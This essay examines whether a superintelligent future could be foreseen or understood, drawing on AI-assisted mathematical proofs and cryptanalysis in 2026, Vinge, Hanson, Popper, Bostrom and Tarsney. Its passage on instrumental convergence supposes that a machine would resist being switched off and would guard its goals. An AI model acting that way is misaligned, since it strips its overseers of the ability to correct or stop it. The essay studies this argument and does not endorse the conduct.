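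Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical about the speed of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability affects the economy only after firms have built products around it, reorganised their work and dealt with regulators. Their argument concerns how fast a capability spreads, so an impressive new model does little to refute it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a later essay on their website, makes an exception for misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for anyone to reorganise. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. The delays that reassure people about jobs may therefore offer little protection against crime or war.

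### What yielded in 2026

Mathematics has changed fastest. On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. As Enter.co notes, the proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved its three-dimensional case only in 2025. The following month, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

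An AI system can do mathematics without a laboratory or anyone's permission, and it can check its work with a proof checker, so this is where intelligence should do best by itself. Some problems may also have been easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

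The attack on HAWK has more practical importance. HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, was designed to withstand quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack by its model Claude Mythos Preview that seriously weakened it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000. The researcher who occasionally guided it was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. The attack still takes exponential time, and full-strength HAWK remains impractical to break, but repairing HAWK would make it less efficient, and its efficiency was the reason to use it.

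*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, observes that the attack extended well-known tools that specialists could have combined themselves, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. This makes the result less impressive for its originality but more worrying for security, because many other systems may have weaknesses that nobody has had time to look for. If running costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, the same work will cost about $100 in five years.

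Greater intelligence may help with persuasion too, even though persuasion depends on other people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people and found that a chatbot that covertly argued against a user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in eight weeks, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation.

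The first of these studies compares AI with skilled people and suggests that ability matters. The second compares two ways of using AI and suggests that ability achieves little unless the listener pays attention to the argument. Neither supports the idea that a clever enough machine could talk anyone into anything. But 21 points would decide most elections if a campaign could get enough voters to have the conversation and the effect lasted.

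The most important task for premise 2 is AI research itself. By April 2026, AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Yet in October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

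These figures are compatible, because writing code is only part of research. If coding takes 30 per cent of the time and AI makes it six times faster, research as a whole becomes a third faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 43 per cent. Researchers spend the rest of their time deciding what to try and waiting for training runs to finish, and those runs need scarce chips.

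In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed the recent leap in the company's models to AI's help in building its successors, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). But he gave no measurements, and Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also attributed much of the improvement to bets made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement.

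Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The October report would then show no speed-up even though the help was large. To find out, someone would have to compare laboratories, or teams within one laboratory, that had the same chips but different amounts of help from AI.

Premise 2 doesn't depend on whether progress is steady or accelerating. It requires only that development continue long enough, because even steady progress would eventually reach any given level of capability unless it hit a limit first. The known physical limits are too far above the human level to stop progress near it, but shortages of chips, data or money could still stall it there for a while. The pace matters more for premise 1, because it affects how long people have to agree on a direction before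 AI can do most of the work without them.

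## What would make a future incomprehensible

Premise 3 holds that human beings can neither foresee nor understand what far greater intelligences will do. The half about understanding is the harder one to test, because people use "incomprehensible" for at least four situations:

1. *Unforeseeable.* Nobody can say beforehand what the future will contain.
2. *Unexplained.* People can see what is happening but cannot say how it works or why it happens.
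3. *Unlearnable.* No human being could understand it, even with an excellent teacher.
4. *Unassessable.* People could learn how it works but could not tell whether it is good or bad.

A future could be incomprehensible in several senses. It may be unforeseeable, like next week's lottery numbers, which anyone will understand once they are drawn. It may be unexplained, as penicillin's cure of a fatal infection would have been to a doctor in 1850 until someone taught him about bacteria. It may be unlearnable, as a mortgage is for a goldfish, though philosophers disagree about whether anything is unlearnable for people. It may also be unassessable. If the members of a society merged their memories every night and separated again in the morning, a visitor could learn exactly how they did it and still not know whether to envy them.

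Evidence that people cannot foresee the future does not show that they could never learn to understand it, though people who write about superintelligence often draw that conclusion. The evidence covers only particular people at one date, without help, so it cannot establish what anyone could learn at any date with all the help they could have. Failures of foresight are also easy to explain without assuming any limit on human minds. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict a future discovery in detail, because doing so would amount to making it now.

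In physics, for example, researchers proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof needs only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, and undergraduates now learn it, yet the result had gone unnoticed for half a century.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge's essay makes one argument about whether we can foresee the future and another about whether we could understand it. The first comes from science fiction, his own trade. Writers who carefully extrapolated from technology soon reached things they could not imagine. They had once been able to set such things millions of years ahead, but by 1993 even a story about an interplanetary empire seemed to need characters who were no longer human. Vinge calls this obstacle "an opaque wall across the future". But the writers' failure to imagine a future does not show that people could not understand it if someone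 else described it to them.

His other argument compares people with animals. Animals adapt to most problems no faster than natural selection allows, while people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thinks machines that ran these simulations even faster would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals.

Vinge does not think greater speed alone would make a future incomprehensible. He calls a human-like mind that only runs faster *weakly superhuman*, and asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A *strongly superhuman* mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's, though he admits it is hard to say precisely how. Elsewhere he compares people among such minds to goldfish among people.

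The example of the dog gives good reason to think that speed cannot always make up for a missing ability. Vinge's conclusion about people also requires some further ability that people lack and cannot learn. The gap between dogs and people does not show that such an ability exists.

### The replies of 1998

Hanson, Bostrom and several other writers replied to Vinge in 1998. Hanson objected to the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each baffled by those well above it. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a huge range of claims, and people are already on the general side. A cleverer mind might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that it could not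 explain them to us. He also thought that talk of an unknowable future had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about it, and he preferred to say that our view of the future fades gradually into fog.

Hanson's argument is strongest against the goldfish comparison. It is weaker as a case that humans could understand the future, because being able to express a claim is not the same as understanding it. He said that some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail, but a program can store an explanation without understanding it.

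Another contributor pictured all truths as a square and human knowledge as a tree branching inside it. A superhuman mind might find every existing branch obvious from birth and quickly add several more, but the new branches would still be inside the square, where a broad-minded person with enough time could follow them. He allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for human memory to hold. That exception could matter a lot, since nobody knows how many such ideas there are.

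Bostrom accepted that future minds might be incomprehensible in one respect. If they had experiences far more blissful than any human being has had, people could know this and still have no idea what the experiences felt like. A description would not help, just as it does not tell someone born blind what red looks like. Bostrom thought people might still predict a good deal about what such minds would do. Human beings already face limits of this kind with one another, yet they understand one another fairly well in other ways.

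### Is anything closed to us?

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a more careful argument for limits in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, cannot grasp what an electron is. Human minds also evolved, so it would be surprising if they could grasp every property.

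McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot form the concept of it. Through introspection we are aware of consciousness but not of the brain, while through the senses we can observe the brain but not consciousness. Theories based on those observations introduce only more physical properties of the same general sort.

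The comparison with monkeys makes it plausible that human understanding has limits, but monkeys do not have language or mathematics with which to extend their concepts. People have used both to understand things that nobody can perceive, such as curved space-time. The claim that theories stay close to what the senses provide is therefore the weakest part of McGinn's case. The long failure to explain consciousness does not settle whether people can understand it. In 1850, heredity had also gone unexplained for as long as people had thought about it, and those still working on a subject cannot tell whether it is unlearnable or only unexplained so far.

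The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. The part of his case that concerns computers has three steps:

1. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that any computer can.
2. Every mind is a physical system, and a computer could in principle carry out its thinking.
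3. So a more advanced mind can surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can use machines to increase both.

Step 1 is about as secure as anything in computer science. Step 2 assumes that computers can simulate all physical processes, which known physics supports. Step 3 does not follow so easily. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding Chinese. A clerk who worked through a superintelligence's thoughts by hand might likewise write down its conclusions without understanding them.

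Deutsch can reply that understanding means creating explanations, which the clerk is not doing, and that people can clearly create them. But then the theory of computation no longer supports his conclusion, and he has to show separately that the human ability to create explanations has no limit. The history of science is encouraging, but it records only successes, and nobody can list the explanations that people never thought of.

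The time in Deutsch's phrase "given time and memory" is also limited in practice, because people die. Suppose an explanation has ten million steps and a reader needs a minute for each. At 2,000 hours a year, reading it would take 83 years. A hundred readers could divide it and finish in ten months, but none of them would have read the whole explanation.

Hanson answered that groups already understand things that no individual does. No one understands every part of the airliners that engineers build and repair. Group understanding is enough for many purposes, but it is less satisfying when someone wants to know why something is true and the reason is spread across a hundred people.

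Good concepts can make an explanation much shorter, but mathematicians know that this isn't always possible. If a formula could take any statement of arithmetic and give a maximum length that its shortest proof could have, a program could try every proof up to that length and so determine whether the statement was provable. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for every statement, so there is no such formula. Therefore, in any one standard system of axioms, some short statements can be proved, but only with proofs too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

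Longer lives would help, but Vinge thinks a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A person who wanted to keep learning would have to keep expanding their mind, and the larger mind might eventually have little fellow-feeling with the original. If only the larger mind can understand the ten million steps, it is debatable whether a human being has understood them.

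### A 49-page proof in half a page

Two proofs from the autumn of 2026 show how these distinctions work in practice. Both concern the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann connected with the prime numbers in 1859. For any number s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part is exactly 1/2. The real parts of these zeros limit how far the number of primes below x can stray from a smooth estimate. If they are all 1/2, the error is at most about √x, ignoring smaller factors. There are roughly 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the error would be around 10¹².

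The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* says that the real parts never cross some fixed boundary below 1. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that it was among more than 350 results OpenAI released on 6 October. kwnorton (2026) explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that one of OpenAI's manuscripts puts the boundary at 7/8 and another at 11/12. With 7/8, the error in estimating the number of primes below 10²⁴ could still be around 10²¹, a billion times as large as under the full hypothesis.

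The paper was 49 pages long and hard to read. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written and within weeks said he had summarised the argument in half a page.

Half a page is a summary, not a complete proof, and it is short only for a reader who already knows the field. Radziwiłł was unusually well prepared, since techniques he had developed with Alexander Dunn contributed to the work, according to kwnorton. Jonathan Keating of Oxford also found much that was familiar, and in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* he describes ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. The proof was unexplained for a few weeks, at least to most mathematicians, but a specialist could learn it.

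### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found it. He published a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. The code filled more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

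thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of the note. Alpöge traces the argument back to Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related result in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method limits how many points have some property by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them, several times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it has m repeated zeros at each of N points,

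mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

With degree 1,000 and ten repeats at each point, there can be at most 100 points. More repeats give a tighter limit. But finding repeated zeros involves differentiating, and whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge instead imitated the repeats with a chain of operations called theta lifts. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be, which was √X for a sum over the primes up to X.

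Alpöge did not fully understand the rest. He warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the proof was extremely likely to be correct but that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

Reading the original code at ten seconds a line would take 24 years of full-time work. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, which would take just over five weeks at that speed. Real study would be far slower. A second version, with about 300,000 lines, is easier to follow. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge was joking when he said the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

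Removing unused code could not have achieved this. ITHome reports that volunteers who tried it cut only about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled. Sernau's team and Claude expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for shortcuts across it, and put it back into compact form. They also replaced some parts with new arguments. Only 6.6 per cent of the original code belonged to the final argument. The rest provided the tools for it, including much established theory that nobody had written in Lean.

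Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of code to check that theorem. Human mathematicians had already proved it and explained the proof to one another in the 1990s, so the length of the code was a poor measure of how hard the ideas were.

Explanations followed quickly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a guide with help from AI, and its second version ran to 265 pages. Superinteressante points out that a central step still relied on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says Rubinstein has also set out the basic argument in 15 steps. One of the argument's main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Simple arithmetic shows why this is useful: a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 but smaller than 1,024 in size must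 be zero. Two attempts to write out the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI did much of the writing and nobody has yet reviewed either in full.

### Which kind of incomprehensible?

Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true, but the date of the proof was a surprise. Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI, and skilled forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems that include this one, by the end of the year. The proof was unexplained when it appeared, and most of it still is. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that "almost nothing" had been learned from it mathematically.

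Nothing so far suggests that people can't learn it. In ten days the code shrank by more than 99 per cent and a mathematician produced an outline of the argument. But no mathematician had read even the short version in full when Sernau released it, and an outline can leave out the steps that are hardest to understand.

We can test whether humans can understand an AI's mathematics by having it teach them. Some mathematicians already use AI as a teacher. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, for example, first asks it for the new ideas and the general picture, then fills in the details himself, Superinteressante reports. If mathematicians taught this way learn to use the ideas on new problems, they have understood them. If generations of good students could repeat every step but never use any of them, that would be better evidence that a subject is closed to human understanding than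 McGinn had for consciousness.

Mathematicians can assess the proof because they agree on what a correct proof is, but they disagree about whether publishing this one was good. Hindustan Times reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, while Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Both understood equally well what Alpöge had done but judged it differently.

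### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians value proofs because they give certainty and impart understanding, two reasons that the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists together. For most of history, people could check a proof only by following it, so they got both at once. With Lean, a program that checks proofs, they can be certain a proof is correct before they understand it.

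The certainty depends on much less than 17 million lines, because a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step against fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. If three checkers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a false proof, all three would accept it once in a billion times. A fault in the logic they share could still lead all of them to accept a false proof. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof therefore come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

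The checkers cannot determine whether the statement at the top of the file is the one people wanted to prove, so a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, long before there was a proof that it could have been tailored to, and a person can read that statement. In a joint statement quoted by Mint, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November that Alpöge's statement of the hypothesis and his proof were both correct.

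An extension of the proof shows what can go wrong. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had applied the method to a wider family of functions. The code passes its checks but assumes three outside results, and Root.cz notes that someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems they are meant to represent.

Mathematicians had relied on proof checkers before. In 2020, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked users of the proof checker Lean to verify one of his proofs because hardly anyone else knew the field well enough, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts. They confirmed it after half a year. But Scholze understood the proof himself and could explain it.

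Outside mathematics, people also rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could do so because they knew what they wanted it to do and could see whether it did. A clinical trial is a weaker check than Lean because it covers only the effects someone chose to measure, in the patients who took part, while the trial lasted.

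If a superintelligence proposed a plan for the next thousand years and gave reasons that no one could follow, people could still test parts of it, as they test drugs. But they could not state "human life will go well" as precisely as mathematicians state the Riemann hypothesis. If they used an approximation, even a perfect proof checker would certify only the approximation. The lack of an agreed statement would be a problem even if people could easily understand every step of the plan.

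## What can and cannot be predicted about such a future

The half of premise 3 that concerns foresight has to allow for partial success. Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree, so anyone who can rule out even one scenario, or show that some probabilities are less reasonable than others, has predicted something. Mathematicians could correctly expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, for example, and still be surprised by the date of its proof. Predictions also don't always get worse with distance in time. We may not know where a traveller will be one hour after she sets out, but still know that she will have arrived after five.

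### Popper's argument

The best-known case against predicting history comes from Karl Popper's preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. His target was *historicism*, his word for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws by which history moves towards its next stage. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument, which comes down to this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
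2. No one can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So no one can predict the future course of human history.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, and it is especially safe for a future in which machines do research.

Step 2 is the controversial one. Popper's short defence is that nobody can know today what people will find out only tomorrow. In 1982 he also published what he claimed was a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Suppose someone asks a machine on Monday what it will have discovered by Friday. To answer in full, it would have to do the week's work first. If that took an hour, it would have made the discoveries on Monday, and if it took the whole week, the answer would come too late to be a prediction.

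This proof concerns self-prediction, so it doesn't rule out a faster mind predicting what a slower one will discover. That doesn't help people predict a superintelligence. The proof also implies that a superintelligence could not fully foresee its own later discoveries either.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If someone correctly predicts what scientists will know in 2100, Popper no longer counts that as future knowledge, because someone knows it now. The claim that nobody knows any future knowledge therefore stays true however much people predict. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. His reasoning doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

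The objection succeeds against a purely logical proof. But a modest version of premise 3 needs only that unforeseen discoveries have shaped history and will probably continue to, which the same article accepts. Step 2 is better understood as a well-supported generalisation with exceptions. For example, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one.

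Step 3 is also too strong if it means that people can predict nothing. New knowledge can influence history without influencing every part of it, and Popper said his argument applied only to the developments that new knowledge influences. He accepted conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought long-range unconditional predictions were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is close enough to this for astronomers to predict eclipses, but human society is not.

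Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so anyone who extends a rising curve assumes that those conditions will last. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Hudelson argued in reply that Popper never showed that there are no laws of social development.

Popper's argument therefore rules out a detailed prediction of future discoveries and what people will do with them. It still allows conditional predictions such as "if digital minds can copy themselves freely and nobody limits the copying, most of them will be poor".

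### Predicting the result without the moves

Even when new knowledge decides the outcome, people who lack it can sometimes predict its effects, as Stockfish's opponents can predict that they will lose. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes the same point about Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell Kasparov's moves from an ordinary grandmaster's, and would guess the same move for either player, but he can predict that Kasparov will win.

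The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts a number on this. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With an advantage of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Now suppose that a spectator can guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time. The chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion, yet the same spectator can confidently expect the stronger player to take about 99 points from 100 games.

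A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* replies that coins behave in the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will be between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, and coins aren't intelligent. This is correct, so an unpredictable path to a predictable result is not a sign of intelligence. But the coin result is predictable because the irregularities cancel out, whereas the chess result is predictable because the player responds to whatever happens. If someone turned over 1,000 of the tails, the share of heads would rise to about 60 per cent and stay there. If someone took away a grandmaster's bishop, she would change her plan and still beat a beginner. Predictions about a capable agent can therefore hold despite many unforeseen disturbances.

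These predictions also depend on knowing what the agent is trying to do. In chess, the rules define the aim. But suppose a player with an 800-point rating advantage has secretly been paid, and is as likely to be trying to lose as to win. She scores about 0.99 if she wants to win and about 0.01 if she wants to lose, so her expected score is 0.5, the same as for two equal players. Her skill makes the result more predictable only to someone who knows her aim. Similarly, people who didn't know a superintelligence's aims could expect it to get what it wanted, but they couldn't predict what the world would then contain. If there were several superintelligences, people might know all their aims and still be unable to predict the result, because it would depend on who allied with whom.

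Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that there are two direct ways to learn a machine's goals. If designers can reliably give a machine a goal, anyone who knows that goal can predict what the machine will pursue. If the machine is a copy of a human mind, it may keep that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Developers can't yet rely on the first method, as the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Even a fairly reliable method would become less reliable over many generations of machines. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing its goals on intact, the original goals would have about an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50 generations.

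### Predictions that don't depend on the aim

Some predictions might hold whatever advanced minds want, and physical limits are the safest basis for them. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called *theoretical applied science*, which uses established physics to work out what machines could do before anyone can build them. Cosmology also predicts that the Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life in roughly 500 million years. But we can infer little from these limits about what will happen within them, since a star's energy could run either a civilisation of musicians or an enormous calculator.

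Bostrom's more ambitious *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach would still have reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't count while it is off. Even a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to keep rechecking the count, if doing so meant giving up nothing it valued.

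Bostrom gives several exceptions. An agent might change its goals because others can inspect them and will trade only with agents they trust. It might also have no use for more intelligence, like the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may have no resources left to acquire. Bostrom also admits that nobody fully understands how superintelligences would behave if they were unsure whether they had rivals.

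The thesis also covers a range of *possible* goals, and the machines people build are not a random sample of these. Suppose that 99 out of 100 possible goals reward unlimited expansion, but developers nearly always build systems that finish a set task and then stop. The prediction would be wrong about most real systems, at least until a few that expand had outgrown the rest. The thesis also predicts only the means an agent will use, so knowing that it will collect energy doesn't tell us whether it will use that energy for something people value.

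Robin Hanson bases his predictions on competition. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he distinguishes what people want from what they must accommodate. Rich people in a mild environment can attend mostly to what they want, whereas poor people in a harsh one have to attend to constraints. He expected uploaded minds to be poor, so he could describe their lives in his book *The Age of Em* without knowing what they would want. He argues that constraints also matter more over longer periods. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals, but nobody can do that for a decade. Similarly, a firm that loses 2 per cent of its customers to a rival each year barely shrinks in one year, but has only 13 per cent of them left after a century.

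Hanson thinks that most people who claim to take a long view assume that competition can be controlled. Commenters on his post gave some reasons to think that it can, at least in part. One points out that the great powers have discouraged wars of conquest since 1945, so weak states that stronger neighbours might once have absorbed now survive. The same commenter argues that competition between groups can protect the individuals within them, because a state that limited its population would have wealth to spare and might defeat states whose people could barely feed themselves. So to predict the effects of competition, a forecaster has to know who the competitors will be.

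Another reader objects to the practical lesson, arguing that if a highly competitive future ends the same way whatever anyone does now, people who want to make a difference should plan for less competitive ones. That advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that those futures are more likely.

Hanson's method produces conditional predictions of the kind that Popper allowed. It predicts that certain ways of life will disappear if competition continues without restraint and circumstances stay the same for long enough. It is difficult to predict whether both conditions will hold, because that depends on politics and on technologies that nobody has invented yet.

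### How the effects of an action fade

People who want to shape the far future have to predict both what it will be like and what difference they will make to it. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how hard this is. He considers actions that aim to put the world into a better state and keep it there, and assumes that events will occasionally cancel their effects. This can happen in two ways. If reformers win constitutional protection for some liberty, a later government may abolish it, or the same protection might have come anyway a century later, in which case their success makes no difference from then on.

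If such events occur at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is

P = e^(−rt)

If an effect has a 0.1 per cent chance of being cancelled each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. Tarsney starts counting 1,000 years from now and treats everything before then separately.

He then compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research to prevent human extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a figure he deliberately made very pessimistic. The table sets the value of the health programmes at 1 and shows how the expected value of the research depends on the rate of cancellation.

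| Chance of cancellation per year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Value of the research if people settle other stars | Value if they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | almost zero | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 33,000 | 0.0012 |

If people settle other stars, the research is the better choice when events that would cancel its effect happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, those events must be rarer than once in 83 million years. The thresholds differ so much because a civilisation spreading through space keeps growing, so a longer-lasting effect reaches many more people.

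Less pessimistic assumptions change the answer. If $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system will one day support a hundred times as much value as it does today, the research is the better choice even on Earth, as long as the chance of cancellation is below 0.6 per cent a year. Tarsney also assumes that this chance stays constant, although many people think that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and that the risks will decline.

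Uncertainty about the rate matters even more. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the rate is 0.1 per cent a year but gives a 10 per cent chance to 0.001 per cent. The chance that an effect lasts 10,000 years is then about 9 per cent, nearly all of it from the lower rate. This is some 2,000 times the chance if the rate were certain to be 0.1 per cent. In Tarsney's example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a rate of one in a million per year are enough to make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes.

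Tarsney concludes that the case for trying to influence the far future still holds, but that it may depend on a willingness to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. He doesn't take a side between people who think rational choice requires this willingness and those who take it as a sign that multiplying probabilities by values goes wrong in such extreme cases.

The model is more discouraging for people who want to influence what later generations value. Tarsney suspects that changes in values and institutions fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can easily undo them or might have made them anyway. Extinction is much harder to reverse. A change in values could last if it came just before certain features of a society became fixed, but people would need to know in advance which ones.

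He thinks the main obstacle is ignorance rather than weakness. Someone with ordinary human abilities who knew the probability of every consequence of every action could write instructions for governments, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it all, but nobody has that knowledge. Popper's answer to ignorance was to change one thing at a time and correct mistakes as they appeared. This works for a law whose effects show within a few years. It is much less useful to someone who wants to affect the year 12,000, because they can't observe the results and correct their mistakes.

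Bostrom adds that nobody can avoid prediction altogether. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz have argued that societies can prepare for the future without it, by learning from experience and building resilient institutions. But anyone who relies on past lessons is predicting that those lessons will still apply.

### The record of forecasts

Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window with just over three years left. Even if machines reach that level in time, his success will be weak evidence of skill. If twenty people had each picked a 25-year period at random from the following century, each would have had about a one-in-four chance of including the right year, and at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963) distinguishes a lucky guess from a prediction that rests on evidence.

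Vinge's reasons can be checked separately from his dates. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) listed what people would see if he were wrong: large software projects would keep failing, demand for computer hardware would fall behind the growth in its power, and software would be too poor to support research on better hardware. Demand has not fallen behind, since AI laboratories in 2026 can't get enough chips. This supports his reasoning better than a correct date would, because he said in advance what would count against it.

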